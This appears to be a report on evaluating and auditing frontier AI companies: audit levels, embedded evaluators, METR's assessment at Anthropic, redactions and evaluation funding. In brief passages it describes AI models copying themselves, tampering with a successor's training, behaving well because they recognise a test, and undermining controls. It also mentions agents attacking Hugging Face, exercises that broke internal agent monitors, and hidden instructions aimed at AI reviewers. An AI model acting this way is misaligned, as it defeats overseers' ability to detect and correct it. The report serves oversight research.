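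The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size n but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, n^(log₂ n) is quasi-polynomial, and for n = 256 it gives 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps, which a large computing centre could manage on ordinary computers. But n^(3 log₂ n) is also quasi-polynomial, and for n = 256 it gives 2¹⁹² steps, far beyond any computer. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a bank can't use the growth rate alone to judge whether its keys are safe. The bank also needs to know how much computation the attack requires at the key sizes it uses, and whether its system relies on the kind of problem that the algorithm solves.

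In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for agreeing on secret keys and signing messages. The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The assessment is dated November, so it must have come out on the same day as the papers, and the panel had presumably seen them beforehand. NIST, the American standards agency, said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

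That was much faster than the checking of OpenAI's manuscripts, but the job was also much smaller. The experts had four papers and one urgent question, whereas OpenAI's 722 manuscripts covered most areas of mathematics and few affected anything in use. The panel's conclusion may not last. If the attack improves as the panel expects, cryptographers will have to assess the standards again, even if the improvement comes with a machine-checked proof.

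### Papers that report experiments

Most machine-learning papers report experiments, and no program can check a conclusion such as "this training method makes models more honest". Rerunning the code shows whether the same numbers come out. Even if they do, the conclusion can still be wrong, for example because test questions leaked into the training data, or because the researchers spent much more time tuning their own method than the one they compared it with.

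Failed attempts also matter more in experimental work than in formal proofs. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 90% of the problems it tried, but this is no reason to doubt the proofs that Lean accepted. If a model instead tests 4,000 ideas, none of which work, and writes a paper about every result that passes the usual 5% significance test, it will produce about 200 papers with genuine data and false conclusions. A reviewer who reads one of them can't discover the problem without knowing about the 3,800 unreported experiments.

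Reviewers also miss errors that are visible in the paper itself. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ to training or no training, and sent them three papers with nine major errors planted in each. On average, the reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine, and training made little difference. Machine-learning reviewers may differ, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to do much better, especially when AI systems can write papers faster than people can read them.

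At least one AI-written paper has done well enough in peer review to be accepted. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI research system to a workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written. One paper scored above the usual threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. This was a modest test, because workshops are much less selective than the main conference.

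AI reviewers could help with the volume, but the models of 2025 were poor at finding serious errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them. Only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among the known ones, though some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. Models have improved greatly since then, so today's reviewers would probably find more, but today's AI authors can probably also write more convincing papers.

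Invented results are harder to catch, because a made-up table can be internally consistent. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had one AI system write papers without real experiments and had others review them. The reviewers often raised concerns about integrity but still gave scores high enough for acceptance. Authors can also try to influence an AI reviewer directly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that instructions aimed at AI reviewers have appeared in published papers.

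A complete record of the project, including failed runs, would let reviewers see how many experiments the authors tried and whether the data in a table came from any of them. Someone would still have to judge whether the experiments supported the conclusion, and models remain weaker at this than at tasks with a clear right answer. Repeating the work independently gives stronger evidence but can take as many resources as the original experiment.

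## Outside audits of AI companies

An AI company holds most of the evidence about its own models, including training records, failed experiments and logs of what the models do inside the company. An outsider who can use only the public product has to take the company's word for the rest. In a company audit, an outside body examines the non-public evidence and publishes conclusions that others can rely on, much as a financial auditor does with a company's accounts.

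### What an audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for outside audits of the leading AI companies. It defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. An audit needs both parts because a company can accurately describe a practice that is inadequate. For example, it might say truthfully that it monitors half of what its AI agents do internally, when half is far too little.

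The plan covers four areas of risk. People may misuse a system on purpose, for example to carry out cyberattacks. A system may behave in ways that nobody intended, by pursuing the wrong goal or making errors that harm its user. Thieves may steal a model or its users' data. Wide use of AI may cause social harms, such as addiction to chatbots or chatbots helping users harm themselves.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because testing one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere. A model could pass every test while the company secures its weights poorly. Checks tied to public release would also miss a powerful model that a company uses only internally, as Anthropic planned to do with the "Model 2" it disclosed in August 2026.

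They also want each finding to list its assumptions and expire when one of them stops being true. Companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

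### Four levels of assurance

Some audits justify more confidence than others, and Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Peak of current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
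| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader judgement of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3 | Few assumptions, and evidence on all relevant systems and processes | A firmer judgement of the whole company, without ruling out deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that tries to mislead | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

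Level 1 was the highest level reached in practice because few assessors had much inside access. Most used only public information and products. When companies gave deeper access, they negotiated a separate contract each time and seldom published its terms. They could also influence when the assessment took place, what it covered and what the assessors published. Such an assessor can report how a model performed on certain tests, but has to trust the company on much else, such as whether the company has a stronger version of the model.

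At level 2, an auditor might also interview staff, read records of safety decisions and see how the company divides its computing power. These sources help the auditor compare what the company says with what it does, but the company still chooses which records to hand over.

That choice is one reason the higher levels are so difficult. Suppose a company shows an auditor the complete logs of one training run. The auditor can check that the logs are consistent, but to rule out a second, unreported run, someone would have to account for all the company's computing hardware. The auditor would also need to confirm that the model under test is the one that customers and employees use, even as the company keeps changing it. Nobody yet has a practical way to do all this while protecting trade secrets.

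Brundage and colleagues recommend research and pilot projects to make levels 3 and 4 possible. One idea is to have an AI system summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly. That would protect the information, but the auditor would need grounds for trusting the system's output.

### An ordinary pre-release assessment

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 is a rough example of level 1. METR (2026) relied mainly on what it already knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic. The company supplied scores on 212 benchmarks and answered a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the controls on it. METR also interviewed one member of the Anthropic team that tracks how AI affects the company's research.

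METR then had ten business days to run a few tests of its own through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. It could read the model's written reasoning, which companies often withhold from customers. In one task, called Sunlight, the model had to do open-ended research and write a report. METR also used the restricted NanoGPT Speedrun and the set of conceptual arguments that it later used for Claude Opus 5.5.

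Two weeks is not long enough to repeat 212 benchmarks, so an error in Anthropic's scores could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text. The summary appeared on 1 September 2026, the same day as Anthropic's report on the model.

In that report, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low and wrote that METR had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". A reader could take this to mean METR had verified the rating. METR described a similar evaluation more carefully three weeks later, writing that its tests of Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and that it had not assessed the model's alignment.

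In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the model did too well for METR to set one. METR judged that the advance was roughly on trend and that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement partly on "a small amount of additional evidence" that Anthropic shared.

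Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1's effect on the company's research was in line with current trends. Such a finding can miss a change in the trend itself. If every release brings a larger jump than the last, each may look unsurprising beside the one before it, even as the pace of progress doubles. An assessor has to look at the company's progress over a year or more to detect this acceleration.

METR's two assessments of Claude Mythos 5.2 show how much an evaluator can gain from wider access. In September, METR tested an early version of the model, again through an API and with some information from Anthropic. METR (2026) concluded that the model was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked, and that it was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully. When METR published these observations on 9 November, it had already finished a much deeper investigation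 at Anthropic, and it referred readers to that instead.

### Testing before a model is finished

Apollo Research, a testing organisation, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators have usually started too late. They received a model's final version shortly before its public release, but the company may have been using earlier versions internally for months. During that time, a misaligned model could copy itself and run without permission, or tamper with the training of its successor.

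Apollo Research cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the finished model could not have prevented it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where agents work and how staff respond to a warning. Outside auditors cannot learn about these procedures by querying the model through an API. Evaluation awareness also makes tests less reliable, since a finished model may behave well because it recognises the test.

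Apollo Research had a stake in this argument because it had spent the previous months preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But others without that prospect had reached a similar view. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not an adequate way to manage the risks, and the AI Security Institute has also found that risks now emerge earlier in development.

Two exercises in 2026 exposed weaknesses in AI companies' defences that even a perfect test of the finished model would have missed. METR's *Updates* describes how one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also succeeded.

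An evaluator who follows a model's development still needs to test the final version. Training continues until late in development, so a model that behaved well earlier may behave differently by the time it is released.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow their progress, because AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors. To bring outsiders in earlier, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its own staff. The heads of other leading companies supported the idea, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would host them too.

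Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Accenture will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question employees directly. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

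On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic also wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

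Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that METR's team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. They work in the company's offices and on its hardware. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, they can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk-assessment team. That team has to answer the same questions as METR.

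OpenAI has offered less. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice. OpenAI has limited what they can see, but Apollo Research may publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work.

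In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that the arrangement does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented it as meeting a different promise, made under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz worries that the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, but hopes the pilot will lead to employee-level access.

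### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed result of such access so far, an assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic announced its October terms more than nine weeks into this eleven-week period, so the assessment only partly tests those terms.

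The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI within the company. It also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model and measurements from different stages of training. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about the figure and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgement.

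The main public evidence is that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index became 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only statistical noise under one method of analysis, and other methods gave a wider range.

Mowshowitz points out that adding Anthropic's newest internal models, which required inside access, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He thinks someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models made that argument much harder to sustain.

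But when METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Another weakness is that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR was confident that the faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw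 "signs of life".

The assessment does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

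### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it could not discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress, measurements from intermediate stages of training, and details of possible bottlenecks.

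According to METR, Anthropic explained that rival developers could have used the removed material to speed up their own work. This is a serious reason, because helping rivals improve their models faster may add to the risk that the audit is meant to assess. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

Anthropic's redactions matter most where METR reports that it found nothing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, so readers can't see which bottlenecks METR considered, how close each one was, or what evidence it used to dismiss them.

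Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders might have found another interpretation, or an error, if they had seen the material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

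People have already drawn large conclusions from the published figures. Cotra used them to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Training compute was not growing any faster, so she reasoned that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become four to nine times as effective. She raised this to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. Employees had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak support because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

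The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also changed its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI had raised the pace of progress by 1.7 times, about five months earlier than in their scenario *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast depends partly on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess.

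Even if the public sees only a redacted audit report, others could read the full version. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain METR's. Either step would give the evidence to people who can act on it, though they would need expert help to interpret it.

### Whether evaluators can stay independent

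The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared as an open letter on the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Several signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from better terms. The table compares the letter's five conditions with METR's assessment.

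| Condition for embedded evaluators | What happened in METR's assessment |
|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control, with no other significant business between evaluator and company | METR took no payment, but one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic |
| Several organisations with different expertise | METR alone wrote the assessment, though Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio |
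| Openness, with redactions that are temporary and protect only critical interests | Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the key evidence |
| Protection from retaliation | METR warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | METR had unusually broad data, but not unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models |

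Evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do, because they share an office with the people they assess, need their cooperation every day and may hope to work for the company later. In one case, METR disclosed that a team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and had declined the offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Brundage and colleagues would go further and require a waiting period before anyone moves between a company and its auditor, in either direction.

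METR questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the company's early-warning threshold and drew attention to how much Anthropic had redacted. An evaluator that had lost its independence would probably have used milder words. Still, this is one assessment by an organisation with a reputation to protect, and a less established evaluator might find it harder to criticise its host.

A company can also influence an audit by changing what it covers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the check did not happen, but not what it would have found. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would help only if a company could not withdraw access once the work had begun.

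Payment creates another kind of dependence. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI, so a harsh finding about Claude could harm its own business. The arrangement seems to fail the forum's first condition, which rules out evaluators that have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

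As a large consulting firm, Accenture is less likely than a small non-profit to collapse if one client leaves, and it knows how companies use AI in practice. Refusing money also does not make an evaluator fully independent. METR takes no payment from Anthropic but can do this work only if Anthropic gives it access, so Anthropic could punish it by withdrawing that access. This is why the forum wants both secure funding and protection from retaliation.

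Financial auditing is a possible model, since companies pay their auditors there too. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. It would be similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States. They also want standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. These measures would take time to set up, and until then a company can choose its evaluator and negotiate its own terms.

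Few people have the expertise to do this work, which is another constraint. An embedded evaluator has to understand how companies train models, how evaluations go wrong and how a model might deceive its testers. The same organisations appear repeatedly. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and staff from METR and Apollo Research helped to write the proposal by Brundage and colleagues. The companies want to hire the same experts, as the job offer to METR's team member shows. A strict waiting period would protect independence but could discourage good people from becoming auditors.

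Accreditation and training could increase the number of auditors, and Accenture may bring in many people who have not worked on AI safety before. But Brundage and colleagues warn against growing so fast that quality suffers and audits become "a checkbox exercise". The public could trust a large team that follows a weak checklist more than METR's small team, even though the large team's audits would deserve less trust.

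### What companies do with the findings

An audit can be independent and accurate but still have no effect. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions about developing frontier models. So far, there are only a few public cases of companies responding to audits, in which they mostly made changes that required little of them.

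After the three-week exercise at OpenAI, the company said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected the systems it was using. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this. A second visit would establish whether the repairs work and whether they have introduced new weaknesses, but it would need OpenAI's permission, as the first did.

Companies have also corrected their reports in response to outside auditors. METR's questions, for example, led Anthropic to revise parts of its 2025 sabotage report. The causes of larger changes in position are harder to identify. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but by early November it told investors that it might soon meet its threshold. METR was on site for most of that time, but Anthropic also had its own data and newer models, so it might have changed its view without any outside assessment.

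Apollo Research proposes to make such effects easier to trace by building each evaluation around a specific safety claim, which the evaluators try to verify or disprove. For example, a company might claim that its monitors would catch an agent that tried to copy its own weights. If the company published the claim and its release plans before the evaluation, and the evaluators found the claim false, outsiders could see whether the company delayed the release, strengthened the monitors or merely reworded the claim.

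## How much evaluation and safety work is done, and who pays for it or requires it

An outside auditor needs tests, methods for interpreting the results, and people who understand both. One way to estimate how much of this work researchers do is to count safety papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) counted them among the 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. The number rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

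### What the counts of papers include

A language model read each title and abstract and picked out papers mainly about safety or ethics. A second version of the model reread those papers with longer instructions and dropped any that mentioned safety or ethics only in passing. To check the labels, Silva ran a model from a different family on samples of the papers. Where the two models disagreed, a human reviewer agreed with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. Errors of this size make the 6.4% approximate, but they can't explain a 13-fold rise in share.

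The definition of safety matters more. Silva counted only work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and put most research on social bias under ethics. Ethics papers made up about 5% of the total in 2020 and 6% in 2025. The combined share of safety and ethics papers grew about 2.4-fold, from 5.1% to 12.4%.

Silva is mainly concerned about what the narrow definition leaves out. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. Several ethics papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English. Silva acknowledges that the definition partly explains the low counts, but AI companies use a similar one to decide which risks to test for.

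*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers three of the same conferences and finds that the share of papers about AI safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. This supports the trend, but both counts used DeepSeek models and similar lists of topics, so they may share some errors.

Few of these papers concern evaluation. Silva classed 13 of the 2,182 as work on auditing and third-party evaluation and 11 as tests for dangerous capabilities, compared with 761 on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In the other count, 55 of 2,328 papers are on dangerous capabilities. That count includes papers from 2026, which may explain part of the difference. Overlap between the categories may also contribute, since each paper could go into only one.

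Both counts miss a lot of evaluation work. METR, the AI Security Institute and the companies mostly publish their own reports instead of sending papers to conferences. The counts also cover only the conferences' main programmes, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. According to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025), the track received 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025. It accepted 25.3% in 2024, or about 460 papers, though most of these probably test ordinary capabilities. In six years of main programmes, Silva found only 259 papers in the group covering safety evaluations, safeguards and related topics.

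According to Silva's figures, submissions to the track grew by 10% in 2025, while the number of papers in the main NeurIPS programme grew by 31%. The track's chairs see the slowdown as a sign of maturity. For 2026, NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and invited papers that study evaluation itself, including critiques and negative results. Some of these would previously have gone to the main programme, so a jump in submissions in 2026 would not necessarily mean that researchers were doing more evaluation.

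The gap between the number of safety papers and the number of other papers can also widen while safety's share rises. In 2025 the ten conferences accepted 1,248 more safety papers than in 2020, but nearly 12,000 more papers on other topics.

In the second count, five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had support from a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the specialist organisations. Open Philanthropy was credited on 120 papers, and the next most credited philanthropic funder on 10.

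### Staff and money

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some used to work at OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The outside teams at AI companies are much smaller, with six people each from METR and Apollo Research.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a small budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says Congress gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, with $10 million of that for CAISI. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) gives CAISI's current budget as $11 million and describes a request to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9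 million to $729.2 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told Congress in January that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

Companies spend far more on capabilities. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, about 450 times CAISI's current budget. The estimate excludes salaries.

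This ratio is a poor measure of whether evaluation is adequate, because testing a model costs far less than developing it. Kapoor and colleagues spent only about $40,000 comparing nine models, and every developer can use the same benchmarks. Even perfect evaluation might cost only a small fraction of what capability research does. The ratio also omits companies' own testing, which is probably the largest part of evaluation spending.

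Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year, about 18 times the budget of CAISI, the American government's testing centre. If Anthropic carries out its plan and the request to increase CAISI's budget is approved, Anthropic will still spend about seven times as much on this one programme as the government spends on CAISI. The public would then depend heavily on checks that the developer pays for.

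### What makes evaluation expensive

Computing is a growing part of the cost of evaluation because agents now work for hours. Suppose an evaluator gives a model ten attempts at each of 95 cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, at an illustrative average price of $5 per million tokens. If every attempt used its full allowance, the 950 attempts would cost $250 each, or $237,500 in total. Testing a dozen models a year in this one field would cost $2.85 million, about a quarter of CAISI's budget. Many attempts would finish early, which would lower these totals.

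A small budget limits how many models evaluators can test, and it can also cause them to miss capabilities if they save money by lowering the token limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the AI Security Institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

Human time often costs more than computing, as the estimate of almost $4 million for timing engineers on month-long tasks showed, and some human comparisons are becoming hard to make whatever the budget. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without, and found that the models of early 2025 slowed them down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that when it repeated the trial with newer models, some developers refused to take part or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed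 up the work and did not want to do it unaided. The trial therefore missed tasks on which AI would have helped most, and the true speed-up was probably larger than the one measured. Many developers also had agents working on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to interpret. METR now considers this trial design unreliable.

### Whether expert judgement is the scarce input

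Benchmarks also need people who can write hard questions and know the correct answers. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such people are the main constraint on evaluation, and that hiring many less expert workers can't replace them. Their model treats a benchmark score s as

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the model's true quality, ξ is a systematic error, such as the effect of leaked answers, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its items distinguish the strongest models. The lower B is, the noisier the score. Each item adds to B by an amount proportional to

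φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

The item's difficulty is θ, the capability of the best models is c, and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained for it. The function φ is largest when difficulty matches capability. An item that the leading models all solve or all fail adds almost nothing.

Esposito and Zhang do not specify the exact shape of φ. One standard choice from educational testing is p(1 − p), where p is a model's chance of solving the item. An item with a 50% chance then contributes 0.25 and one with a 99% chance contributes about 0.01, so about 25 of the easier items provide as much information as one item with a 50% chance.

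As models improve, evaluators have to replace easy items with harder ones, and Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster as items get harder. They think few people combine deep knowledge of a field with an understanding of how AI systems fail and skill in designing tests. Training more of them takes years.

The evidence comes from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. Its data cover more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was 35% to 50% in the upper quartile of difficulty and scarcity, while routine work paid almost no premium.

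The study shows that buyers pay more for difficult expert work, but not that good benchmarks are becoming unaffordable. A 50% premium is small compared with AI companies' budgets. The study does not report how many usable test items an hour of expert work produces, or how pay has changed as models improved. Its data cover training work as well as test writing, and micro1 benefits if buyers believe that experts are scarce.

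Some hard tests need much less expert judgement. Unsolved mathematical problems are already difficult, and a program can check a proof. A program can also detect that an agent has broken into a network. Esposito and Zhang's argument is stronger for law, medicine and the choice of research directions, where experts may disagree even about the right answer.

Esposito and Zhang also expect private producers to spend too little on benchmarks. If a better test is worth a total of $10 million to the people who would rely on it, but its producer can capture only a tenth of that value, the producer has no commercial reason to spend more than $1 million on it. A company can also gain by influencing which skills a benchmark includes. Esposito and Zhang therefore want governments to fund independent evaluation as they fund other scientific measurement. They recommend keeping current test items secret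 but publishing how the benchmark's makers choose them, check for leaks and decide when to retire them.

### When safety work is also capability work

Richard Ren and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that more money for "safety" does not help if it pays for work that companies would do anyway to improve their products. They combined each model's scores on common capability benchmarks into a single number, then calculated how closely that number correlated with the models' scores on various safety benchmarks.

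Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability, including scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company could therefore report progress on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model. Scores on other tests, including some that measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), were much less correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues recommended that the makers of safety benchmarks report this correlation and design tests that measure something other than capability.

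Desai and colleagues found that accuracy scores on BBQ track reasoning, which shows that the problem has persisted. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the approach of *Safetywashing* to a related problem, in which academic papers test an old model and then draw conclusions about what AI can do now.

A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability scores. If a company improves both its general training and its safety training every year, its newer models will rank higher on both kinds of test, even if neither kind of training affects scores on the other kind of test. Comparing models with similar capabilities but different safety training would help separate the two effects. Some safety problems may also shrink because models become more capable, for example when better reading comprehension prevents a harmful misunderstanding. Funders then have little reason to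 pay for the same improvement as safety research.

The correlation can also be reversed, with more capable models tending to appear more dangerous on tests of knowledge useful for building weapons. These tests are meant to depend on capability, and they are still useful for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

The overlap affects the paper counts too. Silva classed 398 of the 2,182 safety papers as alignment training, which teaches models to act as people intend. Such training helps to prevent harmful behaviour, but it also makes a chatbot more useful and easier to sell, and the count can't separate the two purposes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tries to estimate the safety share of companies' research, but warns that even an accurate measure may have little to do with what matters.

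### Tests as training environments

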